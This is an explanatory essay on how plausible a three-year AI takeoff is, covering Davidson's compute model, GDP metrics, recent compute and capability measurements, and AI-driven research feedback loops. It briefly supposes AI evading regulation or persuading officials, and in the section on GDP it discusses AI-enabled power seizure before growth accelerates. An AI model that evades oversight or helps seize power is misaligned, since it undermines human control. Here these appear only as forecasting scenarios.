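# A three-year AI takeoff: how plausible it is and what it would do to the economy

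## What a three-year takeoff means

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being able to do part of the world's paid cognitive work to being able to do all of it. The three-year claim is that AI will be able to do all of this work about three years after it can do a fifth of it. The figure comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He put even odds on a takeoff shorter than three years, provided that AI reaches human level this century.

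This is a claim about what AI can do. How many firms would be using such AI after three years and how much richer the world would be are separate questions, and people who argue about takeoff often have different ones in mind. Davidson cares about takeoff speed mostly for strategic reasons. A short takeoff leaves less time to see warning signs and react, and less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever has it first.

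### Davidson's measure

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, which he calls 20%-AI, to the point when it could readily automate 100 percent, which he calls 100%-AI.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes much more than office work. *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, gives the example of a plumber. Looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what to do next are all cognitive tasks, and only the physical work is not. So 100%-AI could direct every plumbing job in the world even if it couldn't do the physical work.

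The percentages weight each task by its share of everything people earned in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of it, so 20%-AI could add something like $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson concedes that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. But AI might reach 5 percent through a single lucky success such as driving, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed a good deal.

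AI can "readily" automate a task if organizations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could process insurance claims only after the insurer had spent five years rebuilding its records would not qualify, however capable it was. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. A system that can do half of all human tasks automates almost nothing if only one copy can run. 100%-AI is therefore a stricter standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can perform practically every cognitive task, regardless of how many copies can run.

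The most important word in the definition is "could". The definition does not require anybody to have automated anything, so most office workers might still be doing their jobs on the day 100%-AI arrives. The word also makes takeoff hard to measure. Davidson admits that nobody can straightforwardly observe these percentages, and the list of tasks changes as people find new things to be paid for. Two well-informed observers could easily disagree by a year or more about when takeoff began, which is a large disagreement when the central value is three years.

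### Capability, use and GDP

Davidson calls the growth in what AI can do *capabilities takeoff* and the growth in its actual effect on the world *impact takeoff*. For economic purposes, it helps to divide impact into firms' and institutions' use of AI and the change in measured gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Capabilities, use and GDP may grow at different rates.

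Use of AI will probably trail its capability. Davidson guesses that the capability takeoff will take three years, but he expects deployment to take about ten. But the economic impact could also come suddenly after years of very little, if regulation kept AI out of most of the economy until AI could get around the barriers or persuade officials to lift them.

Expert forecasts can put AI's capabilities decades ahead of their full effect on the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires deployment, it was 2116. Rephrasing a question within a single definition can move answers by ten to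 fifteen years, so wording surely explains some of the 69-year gap, but an effect of that size can't explain most of it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, sees the same split in public debate. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI now expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly.

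### Two older definitions

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of takeoff speed based only on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year.

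Davidson generalizes this by using the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he uses, the doubling time fell from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Those ratios are 2.7 and 2.5, which puts the industrial revolution between fast and slow by his definitions.

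The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the time from human-level machine intelligence to intelligence radically beyond ours. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives his three speeds as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Bostrom describes the rate of improvement as the effort put into making the system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. He expected effort to jump once AI reached human level, because investment would rise sharply and the AI would start contributing to the work itself, and he thought the difficulty might well fall. His takeoff begins roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thinks people disagree more about how long the world will have AI that falls short of human level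 but is already hugely consequential.

The definitions can classify the same events very differently. In a hypothetical history, AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work at the start of year 0 and all of it at the start of year 3. Two years later, the leading laboratories have a superintelligence. Meanwhile, hospitals, courts and banks adopt the new systems only as fast as licensing rules, lawsuits and old software allow. World output grows 3 percent a year through year 7, then doubles from year 8 through year 11 by growing 20 percent a year. It first doubles within a single year in year 15. This is a three-year takeoff by Davidson's measure, a moderate one by Bostrom's and a slow one by Christiano's.

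If governments instead banned commercial use until year 10 and then lifted the ban all at once, so that growth jumped from 3 percent to 100 percent, the takeoff would now count as "fast" under Christiano's definition, even though the same AI had improved on the same dates.

Steady technical progress can look abrupt in GDP even without a ban. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that an AI sector can grow smoothly for years while it is too small to matter, and then far outgrow the rest of the economy. A commenter on the post gave an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has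 almost doubled since then from AI alone. Ordinary human growth completes the doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the four years before it look close to normal. So on these assumptions, whether a takeoff counts as slow depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year.

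### GDP as a clock

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues against measuring takeoff by output. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but they might be different advances, and the delays between invention and effect might differ too. Anyone who measures takeoff by growth therefore needs to argue that the two will arrive together. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

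He lists many ways it could. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace clerks, but it might still be worth using to plan a political faction's strategy. Seizing power could also be faster than speeding up the whole world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and fighting incumbents. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might also keep their best systems to themselves rather than sell them. He also cites a historical precedent. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not accelerate much until around 1850.

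The precedent shows that power can shift long before growth does, but not how likely that is with AI, and Kokotajlo himself calls his arguments inconclusive. A year after the essay, he reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies and so can affect the economy before much better versions exist. In support of Kokotajlo's view, a reader commented under the essay that economists who study steam, electric motors and computers have found that such technologies require costly reorganization and may at first lower measured output.

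Davidson accepts much of this. He calls economic measures lagging indicators, and in his own growth model an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises GDP only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay as they are. He still reports GDP figures because output moves with military power, technical progress and productive capacity, and because statisticians already measure it, whereas capability percentages could be artifacts of a model. World growth is also steady enough, apart from rebounds from wars and disasters, that a large jump would have few explanations other than AI. On the figures Davidson uses, its five-year average last passed 5 percent in 1974, so one of his secondary measures is the time from 5 percent growth to 20 percent. Economists also have reason to use GDP because they want to know about wages, tax receipts and interest rates, which depend on what the economy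 produces. Kokotajlo's objection is much stronger against using GDP as an early warning than against using it to describe economic change.

### Four economic terms

*GDP growth*, unless someone specifies otherwise, means real growth: the yearly rise in output after removing the effect of inflation. Output can rise because people work more, because they have more capital (machines, buildings, software), or because the same labor and capital yield more. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) measures the last of these. Economists find it by subtraction:

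TFP growth = output growth − (labor share × growth in labor) − (capital share × growth in capital)

The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. If the labor share is one half, and labor grows 1 percent while capital and output each grow 3 percent, then labor accounts for 0.5 percentage points of output growth and capital for 1.5, which leaves 1 point for TFP. Higher productivity also makes investment more attractive. Once capital has caught up, an extra point of TFP growth in this example raises output growth by about 2 points, so a forecast about TFP is not interchangeable with one about GDP.

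The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Two brands of gasoline have a very high σ, and left and right shoes have a σ of about zero. The value 1 is a watershed. Suppose that an economy consists of two equally important kinds of task, with x the amount done of one and y the amount done of the other, and that AI multiplies x by 100 while y stays at 1. With σ = 2,

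output = ((√x + √y) / 2)² = 30.25

With σ = 0.5,

output = 2 / (1/x + 1/y) ≈ 1.98

Output was 1 in both cases before AI arrived. In the second case, output cannot exceed 2 even if x is infinite, because it is limited by the tasks that AI has not touched. Much of the disagreement between economists and takeoff forecasters is about which case is closer to the real economy.

### Growth rates and levels

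At a constant growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 |
| 26% | 3 | 32 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The last column shows why it matters whether a forecaster thinks about total growth or annual rates. Someone asked how much richer the world will be in 15 years may say "twice as rich" and think that a bold forecast, but it means growth of 4.7 percent a year, not hugely above the recent 3 percent. Someone asked about growth rates who says 15 percent is predicting a world eight times as rich, and may well not realize it. People are bad at compounding in their heads, so the same person can sincerely give both answers.

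Forecasts of growth rates and forecasts of levels can also differ without either being wrong, because a rate usually describes one moment, while a level reflects all the growth up to that point. If growth stays at 3 percent for ten years and then runs at 30 percent for five, the world ends up about five times as rich, an average of 11 percent growth a year. One forecaster could describe this path as growth reaching 30 percent, and another as the world becoming five times as rich.

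Uncertainty makes them differ even more. A forecaster might see a 90 percent chance of 2 percent annual growth and a 10 percent chance of 30 percent. Her average growth rate is 4.8 percent, which would make the world twice as rich after 15 years. Averaging the outcomes of the two cases instead makes it 6.3 times as rich, with almost all of the increase coming from the unlikely case. Her median forecast is a world 1.3 times as rich.

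## The compute model that gives about three years

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gets about three years by treating takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more training compute 100%-AI needs than 20%-AI, and the speed is how fast the largest training runs grow. Davidson guesses the distance from rough evidence about brains and existing AI systems, and simulates the speed with a model of investment, research and automation.

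### The distance

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Davidson assumes that the algorithms of 2020 could have produced AGI, given enough compute and a few years for experts to experiment with it. His median guess for the compute needed is 10³⁶ FLOP, about ten trillion times as much as GPT-3 took. He takes the spread of possible values from *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast based on the computing power of the human brain.

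Nobody would have to run a computation that large, because algorithms improve. If the methods of some later year get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020, Davidson counts each operation as ten. This gives him a single quantity to track:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

His best guess is that 20%-AI needs 10³² FLOP in these units. The effective compute gap is therefore a factor of 10,000, though he considers anything from 10 to 10⁸ plausible. The model interpolates the points between 20% and 100%. Treating all AI progress as movement along one line makes the problem tractable, but it also draws many of the objections to the model.

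### The speed

Each of the three factors in the formula can grow. Davidson splits spending into the world's total spending on AI chips, which he expected to double about every three years, and the share of those chips used for the single largest training run. In 2023 he thought this share could still rise 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 only a 10-fold to 100-fold rise would remain. A developer can raise its share very quickly by buying or renting chips that already exist, but this growth stops when the share reaches its ceiling.

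He uses a semi-endogenous growth model for hardware and algorithms, in which progress depends on research effort and each improvement takes more effort than the last. His fit to past data suggests that every doubling of the total ever spent on chip research produces about five doublings of operations per dollar. The same doubling in software research produces only about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. But the total spent on chip research responds slowly when yearly budgets jump, so he expected operations per dollar to keep doubling only about every three years at first. He expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 2.2 years.

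These rates apply after what he calls "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp what AI could be worth. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's less formal description, demos impress investors, who then pay for bigger training runs. With human effort alone, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once the share of chips stops rising. At those rates, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years.

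AI speeds this up by automating research. When AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, the researchers move to the remaining ones, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It rises further if there are far more AI workers than there were people. Under Davidson's assumptions, the factor is at most 1/(1 − x)³, because he sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.67, so the unautomated tasks limit total output. Automating half of research multiplies its output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.25 to 1.95. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more research. AI also raises world output in the model, and a richer world can afford larger training runs.

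The headline figure emerges in stages:

| Version of the model | Years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI |
|---|---|
| Simple version, human investment only | 8 |
| Full version, human investment only | 12 |
| Full version with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 random draws of the inputs | 3 |

Before automation, the full version is slower than the simple one because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation then cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5.

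Davidson's best guesses therefore give a takeoff of five years, which his handling of uncertainty shortens to three. He discards any draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This lowers the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000 and shortens takeoff to four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work removes another year. Neither step is unreasonable, but people who quote the three-year figure rarely mean a five-year estimate shortened by the shape of the probability distributions.

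### The calculation by hand

If effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, then

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If effective compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 5.7 years to cross a 10,000-fold gap (ln 10,000 / ln 5 = 9.21 / 1.61). To cross it in three years, effective compute has to grow about 21.5-fold a year.

| Gap | 2.5× a year | 5× a year | 21.5× a year | 100× a year |
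|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 15.1 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 million | 20.1 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

In Davidson's model, growth accelerates as AI does more of the work. A three-year crossing might consist of fivefold growth in the first year, 20-fold in the second and 100-fold in the third, because 5 × 20 × 100 = 10,000. Human investment alone could produce the first year's growth. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects growth during takeoff to exceed fivefold a year and says it could reach 100-fold.

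The time needed to cross the gap depends on the gap's logarithm, so each hundredfold increase in the gap adds the same number of years. This makes the result less sensitive to the gap than its range of seven orders of magnitude suggests, but at any given speed the largest plausible gap still takes eight times as long to cross as the smallest.

### Why the gap might be small or large

Comparing people with chimpanzees gives one reason to expect a small gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and perhaps a chimpanzee could not do a fifth of our paid cognitive work, however well evolution had prepared it for the work. AI developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model three times as large takes about ten times the compute to train. By this analogy, the whole gap could be a factor of ten.

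Differences among people point the same way. A brain 10 percent larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. If that held over much larger differences, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. He rightly calls this extrapolation heroic. It implies a tenfold gap, or a hundredfold gap if one assumes that a larger brain needs more experience to learn from.

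His other argument for a small gap is that partly automating a job is difficult, because its tasks depend on each other and employers expect one person to know the whole context. Firms normally take decades to rearrange work around a new technology, and they won't have time if takeoff lasts only a few years. An AI may therefore need to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before it is useful for a fifth of it. Suppose an AI can do four of an accountant's twenty tasks, but explaining each case to it takes as long as doing the work. That AI has not readily automated any of the job. A somewhat better system that can take over the whole case might automate most of the job at once.

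The main reason to expect a large gap is that AI's strengths are uneven. It is trained on far more text than any person could read, it can run continuously, and it learns quickly wherever examples are plentiful or answers are easy to check. These advantages might let it do a fifth of cognitive work while it is still very bad at other parts. Davidson gives the historical example that most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and since then we may have automated more than 80 percent of that era's cognitive tasks with machines that came nowhere near automating all of them.

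Language models show the same unevenness. By extrapolation, they should need about 10,000 times more training compute to solve some language tests than others, and the tasks in a whole economy surely vary more than that. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2. After trying both, Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about 90,000 times as much compute. Tasks that take months could be harder still. If AI must learn some work from month-long efforts instead of ten-second ones, training length alone differs by a factor of about 100,000.

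I find the unevenness argument more persuasive than the chimpanzee argument.

Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same design, so chimpanzees can lag behind people on nearly everything. AI differs from us in how it learns as well as in how much it learns, and it has already passed people at some tasks while barely starting on others. Davidson concedes that the brain comparisons ignore this difference by placing intelligence on a single scale. He still thinks a gap much above 100,000 is hard to reconcile with those comparisons, and his figure of 10,000 is a compromise.

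### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson adjusts the simulation results in two ways. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also lengthens takeoff in general by about 30 percent, to allow for the time it takes to gather data, put AI to work in research and move people to new tasks. The adjustments roughly cancel out at the median, which stays at three years, but they widen the range on both sides.

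His resulting probabilities all assume that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff shorter than | Whole economy | AI research tasks only | Whole economy, if AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The second column gives the time from when AI can readily automate 20 percent of AI research to when it can automate 100 percent. Davidson expects AI research to be automated ahead of the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive work, it may already do 40 percent of AI research. Counting from 20 percent of the general economy therefore leaves out some of the time it takes to automate AI research. The second column is the better measure of warning time inside AI laboratories, and there a three-year takeoff is the less likely outcome.

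In the third column, the median training requirement for AGI is 100,000 times lower. This shortens takeoff for two reasons. The gap cannot be larger than the distance between today's AI and AGI, so a lower requirement limits the gap. Takeoff also begins while the largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, which leaves room to raise that share quickly.

If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a wider gap in difficulty between 20%-AI and AGI lengthens takeoff but makes AGI arrive sooner. This is because 20%-AI is then easier to build, so it arrives earlier and starts speeding up research earlier. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays 100%-AI by three.

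He also finds it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI would have needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That result depends on investment and research continuing at the model's pace. If AI automated the easy tasks but there was then too little good data to automate the hard ones, investors might lose interest, and takeoff could be long even if AGI needed only a modest amount of compute.

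### Objections to the model

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of a draft compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer still thought the project was close to the best this kind of analysis can do, and most of the criticism was more specific.

Some of the criticism concerned the evidence for the gap, meaning how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest. It is unclear why the compute needed to go from beginner to master at Go is evidence about this. Comparisons of brain size are more relevant, but they only give a lower bound, because they leave out the difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. Averaging lower bounds is a mistake. If the gap is at least 100 by one argument and at least 10,000 by another, then it is at least 10,000,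 and the geometric average of 1,000 is too low. This seems right to me as a point of logic, and it pushes toward a slower takeoff.

 The force of it depends on how firm each bound is, and none of these is very firm.

The reviewer's other main objection points the opposite way. Davidson multiplies hardware by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm gives the same gain at every scale. But some algorithms benefit more from extra compute than others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, benefits more than the older LSTM. In one set of measurements, the compute an LSTM needed to match a transformer rose as the 1.18 power of the transformer's compute. At that rate, a 10¹²-fold increase in training compute would multiply the transformer's advantage by about 150 (10 to the power of 12 × 0.18). Three more such inventions before AGI would add a factor of several million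 that the model leaves out.

So the reviewer expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did if a new technique brings AI to human level, and a slower one if Davidson's model is roughly right. Davidson allows for jumps, but he gives only about a 6 percent chance to a large one around the human range, meaning more than ten years of progress at earlier rates arriving at once.

The model's code also uses the gap between 20 and 100 percent to set the difficulty of the tasks below 20 percent. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than she thought, while the requirement for 20%-AI stays at 10³². The code then makes 5%-AI about 12 times easier to train, and wake-up arrives roughly two and a half years earlier, even though she has learned nothing new about easy tasks. If the code instead holds the easy tasks fixed, takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead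 of 8.6. Davidson argues that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20 percent, they are probably close together below it too. That may be true, but it is an additional assumption about the world that isn't visible in the two headline inputs.

Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out data and firms' incentives. Spending follows preset rates before and after wake-up, whether or not AI companies earn enough to pay for it. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE, a later takeoff model from the research organization Epoch AI, and thought it was better than Davidson's at representing how AI earns money and how investors put that money into chip factories.

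Critics have also called the model's GDP growth unrealistic, because the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it works. Davidson agrees, but thinks this matters little for capabilities takeoff, because the share of output that people are willing to invest in AI matters more than the size of that output. Another criticism is that he underrates how much effort large research teams waste. He replies that, unlike in a growing human workforce, the average quality of AI workers need not fall as their number rises, and a laboratory can run fewer copies at higher speed.

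No one has tested the model by comparing its predictions with what happened. The reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, and listing its earliest surprising predictions so people could check them by about 2027.

### Comparison with measurements from 2025 and 2026

Training compute is the easiest input to check. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold), and by a factor of about 10,000 in total. Growth in physical compute alone has therefore already been as large as Davidson's best-guess gap, although it started from GPT-3 and not from 20%-AI.

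This is faster than he expected from human investment, since his fivefold figure included better algorithms. When he wrote, the available estimates for image recognition were that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months or every 10 months. Adding those rates to the measured growth in compute gives total growth of about 8-fold to 11-fold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in roughly four years. If Davidson is right about the size of the gap, current growth alone would produce a takeoff of about four years, and a three-year takeoff would require AI to speed up that growth.

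Training compute may not keep growing at its current rate, however. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is faster than the roughly 1.6-fold implied by Davidson's rates for chip spending and hardware, but training compute can't grow at twice the pace of chip capacity forever. Part of the difference came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI says account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Another part came from using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for all purposes, including experiments and serving customers. Its total share can therefore rise less than tenfold, compared with the thousandfold increase that Davidson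 thought possible for the largest run in 2023. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 10 months, the crossing takes more than five years.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure, because the most important models are often closed and there is no reliable estimate of their training compute. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that one estimate of algorithmic progress shifted significantly when its author dropped two data points, and he suspected that Grok 3 alone was responsible. He thought leaving out closed models probably made progress look slower than it was.

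More physical compute does not always make a model much more capable. Grok 4 had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's estimates, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people blame weaker algorithms. That fits Davidson's formula, in which compute and algorithms both count, but it means the size of a training run is a poor guide to effective compute.

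The *Bio Anchors* requirements are also dated. Astral Codex Ten judges that the forecast's premises were impressively correct but its conclusion was about twenty years too late. Notes from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) put the current range of opinion on AGI at the late 2020s to the 2040s, rather than around the 2050s. AGI hasn't arrived, so this judgment rests on newer forecasts, not on an outcome. The method was also flawed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra estimated how AI compares with the brain partly from how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer whatever the state of AI algorithms in 2020. If the true requirement is lower than 10³⁶, Davidson's third column is more relevant than his first.

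The requirement also determines how close we are to 20%-AI now. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every 10 months since 2020, they became 64 times more efficient in five years, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would be about 3 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP. Under Davidson's best guesses, that is still about 3,000 times short of 20%-AI. If AGI needs only 10³¹ effective FLOP and the gap is 1,000, the same run is already past 20%-AI.

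### Measurements of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index instead measures what AI can do, ignoring the inputs, by combining results from many tests into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its data show a rise of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Progress therefore sped up once and then held steady, whereas Davidson's model predicts that it keeps accelerating during takeoff. But nobody knows how many points separate 20%-AI from 100%-AI, so the share of work AI can do could still rise steeply while the index rises steadily.

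METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this time horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. By May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what the tests could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Most employers would require a success rate well above 50 percent, and the time horizon doesn't measure how much of the economy consists of tasks like those in the test.

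Another signal to watch is how quickly operations per dollar double. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time is 2.7 years five years before 100%-AI. It falls to 1.2 years two years before, and to about four months one year before. Algorithmic efficiency follows a similar path, but Davidson deliberately started it at a slow 2.5-year doubling time when many measurements already showed one to two years, so a short doubling time for algorithms would not mean much. A sudden fall in the hardware doubling time would be more informative, though it would come late.

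None of these measurements shows that 20%-AI exists, and nobody appears to have shown it another way. In 2023 Davidson inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, because automating 1 percent should add about $500 billion a year to world output and AI revenues were less than $100 billion a year. Revenue is a poor test once AI can do more than people use it for. A direct test would have to apply Davidson's full definition to a sample of tasks from the whole economy.

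## Can AI research speed itself up enough?

At recent rates, AI would take about four years to cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap, so a three-year takeoff would require AI to speed up its own development. It could do this by improving chips or software. Better chips take longer to arrive because companies have to build factories and make them, whereas a laboratory can use a better AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately after training it. Most recent work therefore concerns the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms and the better AI then improves them further on the same chips.

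The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. It might not follow, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and progress can slow even while the designers get smarter.

### An equation for producing ideas

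Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

yearly gain in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They get harder to find because researchers can discover each one only once and have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same team can sustain.

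With a fixed staff, then, progress slows. Full automation changes this because R is no longer a head count. It becomes the number of AI researchers that the laboratory's chips can run, which is the amount of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If C stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β and slows when it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the return to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord derives the same threshold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but he uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 when λ = β but generally differs from λ/β elsewhere.

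### Six rounds of the loop

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, who never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). They double the software's efficiency in 12 months, which takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. With the new software, the same chips can run the equivalent of 2,000 researchers.

If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last one, and 2,000 researchers would finish it in 9.5 months. If r is 0.75, it takes 2.52 times as much work, and they would need 15 months.

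| Round | AI researchers | Work needed, r = 1.5 (researcher-years) | Months | Work needed, r = 0.75 (researcher-years) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12.0 | 1,000 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,590 | 9.5 | 2,520 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,520 | 7.6 | 6,350 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 6.0 | 16,000 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 6,350 | 4.8 | 40,300 | 30.2 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 10,100 | 3.8 | 101,600 | 38.1 |

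Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes a little over 13 doublings. In this example, software alone would close it in 4.6 years if r is 1.5 and in 79 years if r is 0.75. The loop still helps when r is below the threshold, because with r at 0.75, a human team that never grew beyond 1,000 would need a century for the sixth doubling alone.

The length of the first round matters as much as r. If it took six months instead of twelve, the crossing with r at 1.5 would take 2.3 years. The first round after full automation could be very short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, once AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If research effort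 rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would be about 32 times as fast. If nothing else held the new researchers back, a takeoff could therefore be very quick even with r below 1, although progress would later slow.

### What history suggests about r

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily over a period, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. It gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace within about 1.5 years.

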